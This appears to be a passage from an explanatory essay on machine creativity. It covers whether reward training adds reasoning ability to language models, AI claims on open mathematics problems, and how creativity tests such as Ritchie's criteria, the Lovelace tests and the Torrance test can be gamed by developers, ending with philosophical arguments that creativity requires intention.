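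### What a reward for right answers adds

Developers also use reward to train language models on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check. They hope the models will discover new ways of reasoning, as AlphaGo discovered new ways of playing. But the reward may only make the models produce more often what they could already produce occasionally, which researchers call sharpening.

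The usual way to tell these apart is to allow many attempts. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. In this invented example, reward training makes a model much better at one problem and makes it forget how to solve another:

| | Before reward training | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A in one attempt | 1% | 60% |
| Chance of solving problem B in one attempt | 1% | 0% |
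| Average over both problems, 1 attempt | 1% | 30% |
| Average over both problems, 256 attempts | 92% | 50% |

The trained model looks thirty times better on a single attempt, yet it can solve fewer problems.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in several families of models and in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a large base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 problems it rarely solved, and for 24 of those problems at least one solution had correct reasoning. By contrast, training a model on solutions written by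 a stronger model did add new abilities.

The way developers calculate rewards helps to explain the pattern. In a common method, the model makes a group of attempts at a problem, and each attempt gets an advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

where rᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, r̄ is the group's average and σ is its standard deviation. If 4 attempts out of 16 are right, each right one gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so training makes the right ones more likely. But if all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the model then learns nothing from exactly those problems that lie beyond its present abilities.

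Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, got round this by giving partial credit. They adapted a computer game called Manufactoria, in which players build factories that sort robots by their coloured tape, and invented a programming language for it that no model could have seen. A small model failed to solve any of the test problems in 128 attempts each. Rewarding it only for complete solutions didn't help. The researchers instead first rewarded it for the share of test cases its program passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 training steps it still solved less than 1% of the problems. Then its success rate suddenly rose to nearly 100%.

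A supporter of the sharpening view could reply that 128 failures don't prove an ability is absent. Training included 768 attempts per step, or over 345,000 in 450 steps, so a solution with a probability of one in 10,000 would have turned up about 35 times. But without partial credit the model made no progress on complete solutions, so the partial credit must have changed what it could find. The researchers had to supply that credit, and it helped because passing more tests led towards a correct program, whereas getting closer to the exit in the hard maze led into dead ends.

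Other experiments suggest that the answer depends on what the model can do before reward training. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) asks whether a model can already carry out each step of a solution separately, and whether it ever produces a complete solution. If it can do both, reward will sharpen its existing abilities. If it can do the steps but does not yet combine them, reward may teach it to do so, but only if some of its attempts succeed. In tests on three small models, Qu found that some models that had mastered every step still learned nothing from reward, because they never produced a complete solution. A few worked examples of combined steps were enough for them to start improving. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite (2025)* similarly reports that reward produced new combinations only in models that already had the component skills.

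Success at combining skills also varies with the task. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Their models learned to solve puzzles that had more numbers than the training puzzles, and puzzles that needed expressions with a structure not seen in training. In *OMEGA* (2025), reward raised a model's score on polygon rotation problems by nearly 70 percentage points, from 13%, but scores on problems that required two separately learned skills typically rose by only about 6 points. *OMEGA* and Sun and colleagues both sort their tests by Boden's three kinds of creativity. Sun and colleagues found that models remained weakest on the transformational kind, which requires an unfamiliar approach.

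Training with reward may not usually achieve what it can in a well-designed experiment. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 published models with the models their developers had started from. Most of the improvement came from finishing an answer within the length limit or from making fewer mistakes. Yang also measured how much the trained models gained on problems that the original had got wrong in all eight attempts, and subtracted the losses in the reverse case. The net gain was at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of problems. When Yang examined 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, the advantage held up for 3.5% of them.

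Cai and colleagues did better by training a model on a few solutions from a teacher, for problems at the edge of the model's ability, and then using reward. Over 256 attempts, their models solved 9.8 percentage points more problems than the base models, while ordinary reward training made the base models slightly worse. This doesn't show that reward alone can add abilities, since Yue and colleagues had already found that a stronger model's solutions do.

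So sharpening is a good description of most reward training so far, but reward training need not always work this way. Sharpening also sets a weaker limit than people sometimes suppose. Yue and colleagues argue that the base model limits the trained one, but a base model can write a correct proof that appears nowhere in its training text. If it does so once in a thousand attempts, a method that makes it do so reliably has solved Boden's problem of pruning without widening the range of what the model can produce.

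### Problems that nobody had solved

Open problems in mathematics make a better test than exam questions, because no solution exists for a model to memorise. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is an evolutionary search system. A language model proposes changes to a computer program, an automatic evaluator scores the result, and the system builds on the better programs while keeping a varied collection of them, as quality-diversity methods do. One of its discoveries was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The best previous general method, from 1969, used 49.

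DeepMind reported that across more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution about three-quarters of the time and improved on it about a fifth of the time. People chose the problems and wrote the evaluators. Anyone can check AlphaEvolve's multiplication method by working through the algebra, so its correctness isn't in doubt. It is less clear how much the language model contributed compared with the evaluator and the large number of attempts.

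Another difficulty is finding out whether a problem is really open. Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, lists on a website. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved ones (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Bloom objected that GPT-5 had only found published solutions he hadn't known about, which was useful library research rather than new mathematics.

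OpenAI made more substantial claims in August 2026. It used an unreleased version of its model Astra on open problems and announced ten results on questions where, by its account, nobody had made progress on the main result for at least a decade. According to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Says Unreleased Astra Model Advanced 10 Long-Standing Math Problems*, the model did the mathematical reasoning, human researchers turned its output into papers, and the model then translated each argument into Lean, a language in which software can check every step of a proof. Mathematicians still have to confirm that each formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters. None of the ten papers had been peer reviewed when OpenAI announced them.

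OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each result. But as the programmer Willison (2026) noticed, it did not disclose how many problems it had spent that much on without solving them. Solving ten of twelve problems would be astonishing, while solving ten of several hundred would suggest that a few old problems were easier than anyone realised.

Other models have since reproduced at least one of the results. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger thezvi quotes a report that two existing models, used in ordinary chat windows, proved the existence of nonsofic groups, a kind of algebraic structure. Whether such groups exist had been an open question. The blogger concludes that the barrier is often asking the right question. This is partly right, but the later models had an easier task, because a request for a proof that nonsofic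 groups exist reveals the answer, a clue the original researchers didn't have.

A test has to fix its list of problems beforehand to avoid counting only the successes. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, does this with 68 problems that were open in August 2026. Bloom, a mathematician, picked them from 652 candidates for their difficulty and mathematical interest. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, and gets one attempt with a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%).

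That score is low, but no one who had tried the problems had solved them, and the budget was far below what OpenAI allowed for its ten results. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, later listed 17 of the 68 as solved. The list includes solutions by people as well as machines, so it doesn't show how many the models could have solved alone.

Mathematical output is now growing faster than people can assess it. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* released 722 manuscripts by a model that was not public. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. A mathematician who read one manuscript every working day would need about three years to read them all. Lean checks only whether a proof is valid, so experts will have to read the manuscripts to determine how many contain an original idea and how many apply a known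 technique to a question that no one had bothered to work on.

### Between the examples, beyond them, or off the line

Franceschelli and Musolesi argue that today's AI agents can produce valuable, new and surprising results, but only of certain kinds. An agent can interpolate, which means finding something between the examples it has seen, and extrapolate, which means going further in the same direction. They say it can't yet hyperpolate, a term from the philosopher Toby Ord for going outside the dimensions in which the examples vary. If you have seen only the numbers 1, 2 and 3, you can get 2.5 by interpolating and 50 by extrapolating. The square root of −1 isn't on the number line, so to get it you need a new dimension. Franceschelli and Musolesi consider hyperpolation essential to transformational creativity.

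The mathematical results fit their description fairly well. In every case people had set the problem, or at least the kind of problem, and the solution used concepts that mathematicians already had. In their own example, from theoretical physics, GPT-5.2 simplified a series of expressions, spotted a pattern and proposed a general formula, which another version of the model then derived and proved. They classify this as extrapolation because the model extended a pattern without changing the concepts behind it. However, a new proof can contain a transformational idea that isn't apparent from the theorem's statement, so mathematicians would need to examine the methods before ruling one out.

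Their explanation for the limit is less convincing than their description of the results. They argue that an agent stays within what people have already thought because it chooses each action by predicting likely text. This resembles Cropley's mistake. A long series of steps can produce something new even if each step is likely, and a checker can pick out the rare series that works. Franceschelli and Musolesi also accept that further training could push a model away from human habits, which is how AlphaGo came to play its 37th move.

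It is also unclear which dimensions we should count. If we write every number as a pair, with 1 as (1, 0) and 2 as (2, 0), then the square root of −1 is (0, 1). Someone who starts with pairs can reach it by changing the second number, which looks like extrapolation. A language model's training data covers complex numbers, curved space and twelve-tone music, so almost any idea might lie within some space that the model has learned. The claim that a model can't hyperpolate is therefore meaningful only if we specify the domain and how we describe it.

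One proposed test does specify them. Researchers train a system on examples in a certain number of dimensions, then ask it to extend those examples into a space with one more dimension. But Franceschelli and Musolesi doubt that anybody could design such tests for every use of AI, since choosing the extra dimension is itself a creative act. They suspect that testing for transformational creativity may be impossible in general, and that we might recognise it only when an agent starts a new style of art or invents a new kind of geometry. Either would be a clear counterexample to their claim. Until then, the claim reasonably summarises what agents have done, but it is a weaker guide to what they can do.

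### Training a model on the past

Another option is to test whether a model could have made a transformational discovery that people have already made. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has suggested giving a system only what people knew shortly before Einstein's theory of relativity and seeing whether it comes up with the theory. This test is appealing because the discovery is certainly transformational, the answer is known, and a model that had never read about relativity couldn't be repeating it.

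The test would be difficult to run. The developers would have to keep every later footnote, preface and wrongly dated book out of the training data, because a single page on relativity could spoil the result. There is also far less text from before 1905 than from today, so the model might fail only because it had too little to learn from.

Deciding what to ask the model would be just as hard. If the researchers asked what follows when everyone measures the same speed of light, they would have taken the most important step themselves. Critics made the same complaint about BACON.

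Judges could also disagree about how to mark the answers. The physicists Joseph Larmor and Hendrik Lorentz had published the central equations of special relativity, now called the Lorentz transformations, before Einstein's 1905 paper. A model that wrote down the right equations might only have repeated or extended their work. To match Einstein, it would have to give up the old assumptions about space and time, and the judges would have to find this in its explanation. They would also have to count the failures, because if one answer in ten thousand contained the theory and only a modern physicist could pick it out, the physicist would deserve much of the credit for the discovery.

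Some of these problems disappear if the cut-off date is the present. Epoch AI reported that, as of late October 2026, every model it had tested on the Erdős problems had a published knowledge cut-off earlier than any of the solutions, so the models couldn't have learned the solutions in training. Researchers can also create new problems in bulk. *ALPS (2026)* generates new mathematical laws and tests whether a model can either construct an infinite structure that obeys the law or prove that none exists. It checks beforehand that a finite search can't settle the question. Eight configurations of automatic provers settled only 2.2% of a pool of 4,141 laws. The best language model gave verified answers for 14% of the easier set and constructed nothing for the harder one.

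These tests let developers use all the text they have, and they need no historical research. But in each one, the question comes from people or from a program they wrote. A model trained only on older text could be given the physics of 1904 and no question, and historians would know which of the problems it raised had turned out to matter. Nobody could grade the same exercise for today's physics, because we don't yet know which problems will matter.

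## How can creativity be tested without rewarding an imitation of it?

Once a researcher publishes a test of creativity, developers can build machines to pass it. This happened to the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The Loebner Prize was a regular contest based on the test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, people on all sides conceded that entrants designed their programs solely to win the prize for the year's best competitor, with no thought that the same strategies would pass the full test. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001) argued in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* that the test's structure encourages developers to rely on tricks.

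Creativity is hard to test because there is no agreed definition to check the top-scoring system against. A score also becomes less reliable once developers optimise for it (Goodhart's law), so a good test has to keep working even when they do.

### Scoring a program by its outputs

Ritchie (2007), in *Some Empirical Criteria for Attributing Creativity to a Computer Program*, proposed 18 criteria for judging a program only by what it produces, not by how it works. People rate each output from 0 to 1 for typicality and for value. For a joke generator, these ratings measure whether the output is a joke and whether it is funny. The criteria also refer to the inspiring set, the existing works that influenced the program, either directly or through its designer.

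Ritchie works out novelty from whether an output is untypical and whether it lies outside the inspiring set, instead of asking judges to rate it. He wants to measure personal creativity, and a judge might mark a joke down because somebody told it a century ago, even if neither the program nor its designer had come across it.

Suppose a joke program has an inspiring set of five jokes and produces ten outputs. Two are copies from the inspiring set, both typical and good. The other eight are new. Five of these are typical, including two good ones, and three are untypical, including one good one. Some of Ritchie's criteria would give these scores:

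| What the criterion measures | Score |
|---|---|
| Share of outputs that are typical jokes | 0.70 |
| Share of outputs that are good | 0.50 |
| Share of the inspiring set that the program reproduced | 0.40 |
| Share of outputs that are outside the inspiring set | 0.80 |
| Share of new outputs that are both good and untypical | 0.13 |

Ritchie's third criterion rewards copying and his fourth penalises it. He includes both because reproducing known work mechanically can be a useful early achievement, though a creative program should go further. He meant researchers to choose among the criteria, but several used them as a checklist in which every item counted equally.

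The scores also depend on how high a rating must be to count as good. For WASP, a program that writes Spanish verse, the share of good outputs was 24% with a high threshold, 50% with a medium one and 68% with a low one. Ritchie suggests basing the threshold on ratings of human work. He describes a melody generator that Haenen and Rauchas tested. Of its 21 tunes, 16 passed a middling threshold for quality, but only 8 passed when the threshold was the judges' average rating of melodies by people. Haenen and Rauchas concluded from one untypical but good tune that their program could produce creative melodies. This is weak evidence, since one tune in 21 could easily be luck.

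Jordanous (2010) turned Ritchie's criteria into an objective in *A Fitness Function for Creativity in Jazz Improvisation and Beyond*. Her program evolved a population of jazz improvisers, each consisting of settings such as tempo, note length and pitch range. A listener heard two improvisations from each improviser and rated how typical of jazz they were and how much she liked them. The program calculated what share of the criteria each improviser satisfied and bred from the highest scorers.

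Over several runs the music went from nearly random noise to something more pleasing and more like jazz. But Jordanous was the only listener, and she left open whether the system had become more creative. Optimising for a score based on ratings of liking and typicality should produce likeable, typical music, and a competent imitator of Charlie Parker would score well on both.

### A random search that passes

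Ventura, in *A Reductio Ad Absurdum Experiment in Sufficiency for Evaluating (Computational) Creative Systems*, tried to break the criteria with an imaginary program called RASTER, which makes black-and-white pictures of recognisable scenes. It works like this:

1. Make a picture of 450 × 350 pixels, setting each pixel to black or white at random.
2. Pick a random picture from the web and convert it to black and white.
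3. Measure the difference between the two pictures. If it is below a threshold, output the random picture. Otherwise start again.

Ventura uses a single rating, how recognisable a picture is, for both typicality and value. With a strict enough threshold, RASTER outputs only recognisable pictures. He argues that RASTER has no inspiring set, because the web pictures do not guide how it makes its candidates. Fifteen of the 18 criteria then become redundant, undefined or automatically fixed. RASTER gets full marks on the remaining three, which measure the average value of the outputs, the share that are good and the share that are not copies from the inspiring set.

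In practice RASTER would never finish. Each picture has 157,500 pixels, so the chance that a random one exactly matches a given web picture is 1 in 2¹⁵⁷⁵⁰⁰, a number with more than 47,000 digits. Ventura therefore describes a faster version, iRASTER, which mutates and recombines a set of example pictures instead of starting from noise. iRASTER satisfies six of the seven criteria that apply to it.

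Ventura is confident that RASTER isn't creative, so a high score on the criteria can't be sufficient for creativity. Ritchie never claimed that it was, so this refutes only those who treat a high score as proof of creativity. The criteria may still be useful for describing a program.

RASTER also exposes a gap in the check for copying. As the threshold approaches zero, every output becomes an exact black-and-white copy of a picture on the web. The program still gets full marks for not copying, because the criterion compares its outputs only with the inspiring set, which is empty. Comparing them with everything the program had access to would reveal the copying.

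Ventura suggests requiring a program to satisfy a wide variety of criteria, though he admits that RASTER satisfies every criterion that applies to it. He also suggests measuring efficiency as the number of finished works divided by the total number of finished and discarded works. A program that keeps 10 pictures and discards 990 scores 0.01. This would rule out RASTER, but it would also penalise a poet who throws away 99 drafts. A developer could get round the measure by moving the search into training, because it doesn't count the enormous number of adjustments made before a trained model can write an acceptable poem at the first attempt.

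### Skill, appreciation and imagination

Someone who saw only RASTER's pictures might think well of it, so it seems sensible to examine how a program works too. In *Creativity Versus the Perception of Creativity in Computational Systems*, Colton (2008) imagines an exhibition with two paintings of seemingly random dots. One artist explains that each dot represents a friend, and that its colour shows how he feels about them and its position shows how close they are. The other says he dabbed on random colours. A visitor decides to buy the first painting, but when he returns he can't tell which one it is, so he buys neither. Colton considers this perfectly reasonable, because people value how an artist made a work as well as how it looks.

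Colton proposes that creative software must show skill, appreciation and imagination. Without skill it would produce nothing, without appreciation it would produce nothing of value, and without imagination it would produce only pastiches. AARON could paint skilfully and invent scenes, but it could not judge its own pictures, so Colton does not call it creative. He does call NEvAr, an evolutionary art program that can score its own pictures, creative.

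Colton's program HR invents mathematical concepts and builds on those that score highest for interestingness. Given only the ability to multiply two numbers, it found that odd refactorable numbers are perfect squares. A number is refactorable if the number of its divisors is one of those divisors. For example, 9 has three divisors, and 3 divides 9. Colton says that if a child found this result in ten minutes, we might call the child imaginative.

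Colton asks whether people perceive these three qualities, but a flattering description can create that perception. Ventura argues that even RASTER shows imagination by searching at random, appreciation by comparing pictures, and skill by outputting only recognisable ones. Few people who had read these three steps would agree, but a gallery visitor who had read only a wall label might.

Colton's painting program, The Painting Fool, has a website written in the first person, as if by the program, with videos that show each painting being made stroke by stroke. Colton has anecdotal evidence that people value the paintings more when they can watch this process. But the first dot painter's painting would look the same if he had invented the story about his friends. If developers get credit for perceived imagination, they may find it easier to improve the story than the program.

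Colton, Pease and colleagues argue in *Stakeholder Groups in Computational Creativity Research and Practice* that creativity depends on perception, much as colour does. They think an authority such as the director of the Tate galleries can sometimes make an artist creative by calling them creative. This may describe how artists gain reputations, but it gives a tester no way to say the authority was wrong.

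Moruzzi (2020), in *Measuring creativity*, relies less on the observer. Her measure is

C ∝ N + D + V + E

where N is naivety, or how little the system already knew about the task, D is how novel and how far apart the ideas it connects are, V is its ability to evaluate its own work, and E is its efficiency. She requires the evaluation to be the system's own. In an example she takes from Gaut, a trainer removes a chimpanzee's painting at the moment it looks good, whereas the chimpanzee would have gone on adding paint until it was a mess. The same doubt arises when a person picks the best of a model's hundred poems.

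These qualities are hard to fake with a good story if someone inspects the system. But Simonton's objection to adding up ratings still applies, because a complete beginner who can't judge her own work gets full marks for naivety. A language model's naivety is also hard to judge, since its training text covers almost every subject.

### The two Lovelace tests

A machine passes the first Lovelace Test, by Bringsjord and colleagues, if it produces an output by a process it can repeat, and neither its designer nor anyone else with the designer's knowledge and resources can explain how it did so. Requiring a repeatable process rules out hardware faults.

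Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, reports the criticism that no machine could pass the original Lovelace Test, which requires output that the machine's builders can't explain, because anyone able to build the machine could explain its output given enough time. If the machine learns, they could work out what data led to the output. Whether this criticism holds depends on what counts as an explanation. A chatbot's engineers can describe its training in detail without being able to say why it compared sleep to a harbour. If describing the training is enough, no machine passes, but if the engineers have to explain the particular words, almost any large model passes, even when it writes nonsense.

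Like Turing's appeal to surprise, the test makes creativity depend on somebody's ignorance, here the designer's. The oscillator circuit at Sussex might have passed before the team traced its signal to a computer monitor, but the same circuit would have failed afterwards. A developer who optimised for this test could succeed by making systems harder to understand.

In Riedl's version, a human evaluator chooses a type of work and a set of constraints. In his example, the evaluator asks for a love story in which aliens kidnap a boy, and the girl he loves has to save the world with a talking cat as her helper. The evaluator decides whether the result meets the constraints, and a referee can veto demands that would be unrealistic for an average person. Each evaluator starts with one constraint and adds another each round until the machine fails.

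If a machine fails in rounds 4, 7 and 10 with three different evaluators, it has passed 3, 6 and 9 rounds, an average of 6. Riedl describes his score as the average number of rounds passed, but his formula averages the rounds in which the machine failed, which gives 7. The survey *Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021) points out that the method needs a lot of human labour.

In 2014 Riedl wrote that no existing story generator could pass, mostly because they needed someone to describe the story's world in advance. A current chatbot can write the story about the talking cat in seconds, which is impressive, but the evaluator supplied the cat and the aliens. Riedl also disregards aesthetic quality, and the work only has to match what an average unskilled person could produce. A system can therefore do very well by following strange instructions in a dull way. *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence*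 (2025) says that a system gives compelling evidence of intelligence if it meets such constraints as well as an average person does, which is different from claiming that the system is creative.

Riedl's test still has a great advantage over a fixed set of questions. Evaluators make up the constraints themselves, so a developer can't prepare the answers beforehand.

### Giving machines the tests that people take

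Psychologists already test people's creativity. In the Alternative Uses Task, people think of uses for an everyday object, such as a brick. Ismayilzada and colleagues list four qualities on which this task and the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking are commonly scored: fluency (how many relevant ideas somebody has), flexibility (how many different categories the ideas fall into), originality (how rare they are) and elaboration (how detailed they are).

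In 2023 researchers gave the Torrance test to GPT-4, but a language model's score is difficult to compare with a person's. Fluency, for example, is measured by the number of ideas, and a model can keep listing uses for a brick long after a person would run out of time or ideas. A model can also easily add detail to every idea.

Originality scores can reward a model for repeating one unusual idea. Suppose that, when asked for uses for a brick, one person in a hundred suggests grinding it into pigment, and a model suggests this in 90 runs out of 100. Compared with the human answers, all 90 suggestions count as rare. But if the tester pools the hundred people and the hundred runs, 91 of the 200 lists include pigment. Testers who score each run separately would miss the loss of variety that often follows preference tuning.

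Training data also complicates testing, because textbooks, research papers and advice columns have discussed uses for bricks for decades, and a model may have learned from many of them. An answer that few test-takers give could therefore be common on the web. Testers can compare a model's scores on well-known prompts with its scores on new, unpublished ones. If it does much better on the well-known prompts, its scores on those probably depend partly on memory. Equal scores don't rule out memory, since the new prompts may still resemble old ones. An unfamiliar object, for example, can have the same uses as a brick.

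Reports also need to distinguish between beating the average person and beating the best people. Suppose that people's scores on a test follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and a model always scores 60. The model beats the average person, and about 84% of people overall. But among a hundred people, about sixteen would beat it, and the best would typically score about 75. One newspaper could use these results to report that AI is more creative than people, and another could use them to report that the most creative people are well ahead of AI.

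The number of attempts matters too. If a researcher runs the model a hundred times and keeps the best list, she should compare it with the best list from a hundred people, or with the best of a hundred lists from each person, because otherwise she may be measuring her own ability to choose good lists.

### Readers, experts and labels

Most creative work has no correct answer to check it against, so people have to judge it. Ismayilzada and colleagues report that non-experts often disagree about a field's work, and that even when they agree, their judgements don't match those of experts. Researchers therefore generally recommend the Consensual Assessment Technique, which relies on the collective judgement of experts in the field.

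Agreement makes a rating more dependable, but experts can all follow the same fashion, as van Gogh's contemporaries perhaps did. Lay readers are also the right judges for some purposes, such as choosing a verse for a café wall. A test should report the two groups' ratings separately, because an average could hide that a poem pleased one group and bored the other.

Judges in a blind test don't know who made each work, so they can't mark it down just because a machine made it. Often they have to guess whether a person or a machine made it. Colton thinks this is the wrong question, and he wants pictures put on sale with full disclosure of their origin, as in a real gallery. He expects machines would currently lose such a contest. People assume software can't be creative, so they think less of its pictures, and their low opinion then seems to confirm the assumption.

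Testers can measure the effect of the label by giving some readers false ones. Suppose that four groups rate poems out of ten, with these made-up results:

| Real author | Labelled as human work | Labelled as machine work |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| Machine | 6.6 | 5.8 |

Changing the label from human to machine lowers a poem's rating by 0.8, whoever wrote it. With the label held fixed, the person's poem is rated only 0.4 higher than the machine's. Researchers who used only truthful labels would find a gap of 1.2 and might attribute all of it to the writing. Removing the labels would hide their effect, which is most of the reason readers in a bookshop choose the human poet.

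The 0.8 is a bias if readers were supposed to be rating rhythm or imagery, because the words are identical. But a reader who wants a poem to come from somebody's experience can reasonably change her rating when her belief about the author changes, because she cares about the poem's history, as with the banknote. Hiding the author makes sense when judging the poem, but judging the poet requires information about how the work was made, preferably from someone who isn't selling it.

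### When someone tries the idea

A poem is complete when readers judge it, but reviewers who rate a research proposal for novelty and likely success have to guess what will happen when somebody does the work. Si and colleagues found in 2025 that research ideas from language models, which reviewers had rated as novel, were rated lower once people carried them out.

The heated bicycle saddle shows how this can happen. The product of its novelty and usefulness scores was 0.38. If someone built the saddle and it burned its first rider, a judge might lower the usefulness score from 0.40 to 0.10, and the product would fall to 0.095. The roll-out cover sounds less exciting, but people can predict fairly well how a cover will work. Strange-sounding proposals are more likely to have hidden faults, so a system rewarded for sounding novel will tend to find proposals with such faults.

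Ideas selected for their high ratings normally get somewhat lower ratings once someone carries them out, because the high ratings were partly luck, as they were for the editor's thousand stories. To show that machines' ideas have a special problem, a researcher has to carry out people's ideas as well and see whose ratings fall further.

Ratings for novelty are also limited by what the reviewer has read, since calling an idea new can mean only that she hasn't come across it before. If a model rewords a method from an obscure paper, the idea may seem original. Carrying it out won't expose the copying, and it may even work very well, because somebody has already shown that it does. Gupta and Pruthi (2025) therefore checked for undisclosed copying in research produced by AI. Software that looks for shared phrases can't rule this out, because two descriptions of the same method may share almost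 no phrases. Somebody who knows the field has to compare the methods step by step.

### Making a test harder to game

The tests with the fewest loopholes would borrow from several of these. Like Riedl's evaluators, the testers would write new tasks for each round, and keep the marking scheme secret. Developers could still optimise for a secret scheme if they could enter as often as they liked and see their scores each time. The melody program reached ten out of ten without a description of its scoring rule, using only the score after each change. So the testers would also have to limit the number of entries and retire each set of tasks after using it.

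They would also ask for many outputs and choose for themselves which ones to examine. If 5% of a system's works contain copying, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. A large sample also shows whether a storyteller keeps reusing the same names and images, such as Elara and the cold side of the bed. Ritchie suggests measuring how tightly a program's outputs cluster, although he leaves open whether a wide range is more creative than a narrow one. A painter, for example, might do her best work by spending years on one motif.

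To check the sources, the testers need to know what went into the system. Ritchie describes a method that he developed with Colton and Pease for programs with a store of knowledge. They remove one piece of knowledge, K′, run the program again and see which good outputs have disappeared. The degree of what they call fine-tuning (here meaning that somebody arranged the knowledge to produce particular results) is

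ft(K′) = known works lost / new works lost

where the known works are those in the inspiring set. If removing a rule costs the program six known works and two new ones, the score is 3. Any score above 1 means that the rule did more to reproduce old works than to find new ones.

Testing exactly whether a large language model's output depends on particular texts would mean retraining the model without them, which is usually far too expensive. Searching the training data for close matches is cheaper. Ritchie proposes treating anything within a chosen distance of the inspiring set, the examples used to build the system, as a copy. This would catch a lightly altered picture or sentence. But if the developer keeps the training data private, outsiders can't do the search and should be more cautious about calling the system's work original.

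The last check is to wait until people have used the work. An engineer can build the saddle, a laboratory can run the experiment, and a reader can see whether she still wants to reread the poem next year. This check is difficult to game because a fault the first reviewers missed has many more chances to show. It is also slow and expensive, and any deadline will be partly arbitrary. Spencer Silver's weak adhesive took twelve years to reach the shops as the Post-it Note, so a panel that judged every invention after three years would have failed it.

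## Does creativity require intention or consciousness?

Many philosophers think that a work is creative only if somebody meant to make it. A poem that people still reread after ten years was probably worth writing, but on this view that doesn't settle whether it is creative. Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026), in *Creativity Reconsidered*, state this view, the intentional agency condition, in a strong form that requires purposeful, self-aware action. In this debate, acting intentionally usually means acting on a goal that you consciously represent and want to reach. The condition therefore requires both having a goal and being conscious of it, and some replies accept one requirement but reject the other.

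### Spilled paint

The best-known argument for the condition is a story by Berys Gaut. You walk through a studio and accidentally knock over some paints, which spill onto a canvas and form a beautiful and original painting. The painting meets the standard definition, but Gaut says you were not creative, because it was pure luck. If you then decided to keep the painting because it looked good, that decision might be creative, but it would come after the painting was made.

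The story is convincing about luck, but the spill lacks both intention and anything about you that made a good painting likely. To find out which of these matters, we need a process that reliably makes good paintings without intention. In *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation*, Brainard points out that something can be neither accidental nor intentional, like her houseplants growing towards the window. She warns that the same may be true of a chatbot's poem. Her example also shows that the spill can't settle whether creativity requires intention, because ruling out accidents doesn't rule out everything unintended.

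Gaut's examples from nature are better, because luck plays a smaller part in them. An oyster can make a beautiful new pearl and a tree can grow an elegant canopy, but he denies that either is creative. Paul and Stokes argue similarly in *Attributing Creativity* that calling a sunset creative is nonsense. Not everyone shares these intuitions. Boden calls biological evolution hugely creative, even though it has no intentions.

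### Praise and responsibility

Paul and Stokes also argue that to call somebody creative is to praise them, and that we can't properly praise people who aren't responsible for what they did. Since we don't praise people for accidents, they conclude that creativity requires intentional agency. They apply this argument to image generators in *Computer creativity is a matter of agency*. They agree that the pictures can be captivating, but maintain that real creativity is an expression of agency.

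Brainard asks what sort of responsibility creativity would require. According to the philosopher Gary Watson, we can attribute an action to someone in the relevant sense only if it discloses what they stand for. In 2023 Brainard had ChatGPT write a funny sonnet about cheese, and she finds it highly implausible that the sonnet discloses ChatGPT's deep appreciation of cheese. Another philosopher, Susan Wolf, thinks we should admire or criticise makers only if they can appreciate the world as we do. If El Greco had an astigmatism that prevented him from seeing how elongated his figures were, Wolf thinks it would be a mistake to judge him by what we see in them.

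These are good reasons not to admire ChatGPT as we admire a poet, but weaker reasons to deny that it is creative. A ghostwriter who hates cheese could write the same sonnet for a dairy, and it would show little about her except that she is professional. Wolf's El Greco might lose credit for his elongated figures, but few people would conclude that he wasn't a creative painter.

The link between praise and control is also doubtful. People praise a singer's voice without supposing that she chose it. Kauppinen's *Creativity, Spontaneity, and Merit* starts from a character in a Sally Rooney novel who takes a compliment as praise for how she thinks and feels. Kauppinen agrees with her that this is what earns creative merit. The usual theories of praise, which philosophers developed for moral cases, emphasise effort and control, so this view is puzzling on those theories.

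### Following the plan and finding out

Brainard thinks creativity also requires curiosity. She starts with Gaut's ignorance principle, under which nobody can be creative in making something if they know precisely, in advance, both what they are aiming at and how to achieve it. For example, suppose one carpenter builds a dollhouse by copying an ornate plan from a library book, step by step, while another starts with a vague vision and keeps trying things and adjusting them. Both dollhouses are beautiful, but only the second carpenter was creative.

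Brainard's explanation is that creative work involves finding something out. Finding something out isn't sufficient for creativity, because a student who comes to understand chemical bonds by reading a textbook has done that without being creative. So Brainard also requires agency, and combining the two leads her to curiosity, a motivation to pursue things like knowledge and understanding. She argues that the language models of 2023 lacked this motivation.

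This handles the case of the spilled paint well, since the visitor wasn't trying to find anything out. By Brainard's standard, a machine that makes one good picture and then breaks could still have been creative once, if it was curious while making the picture.

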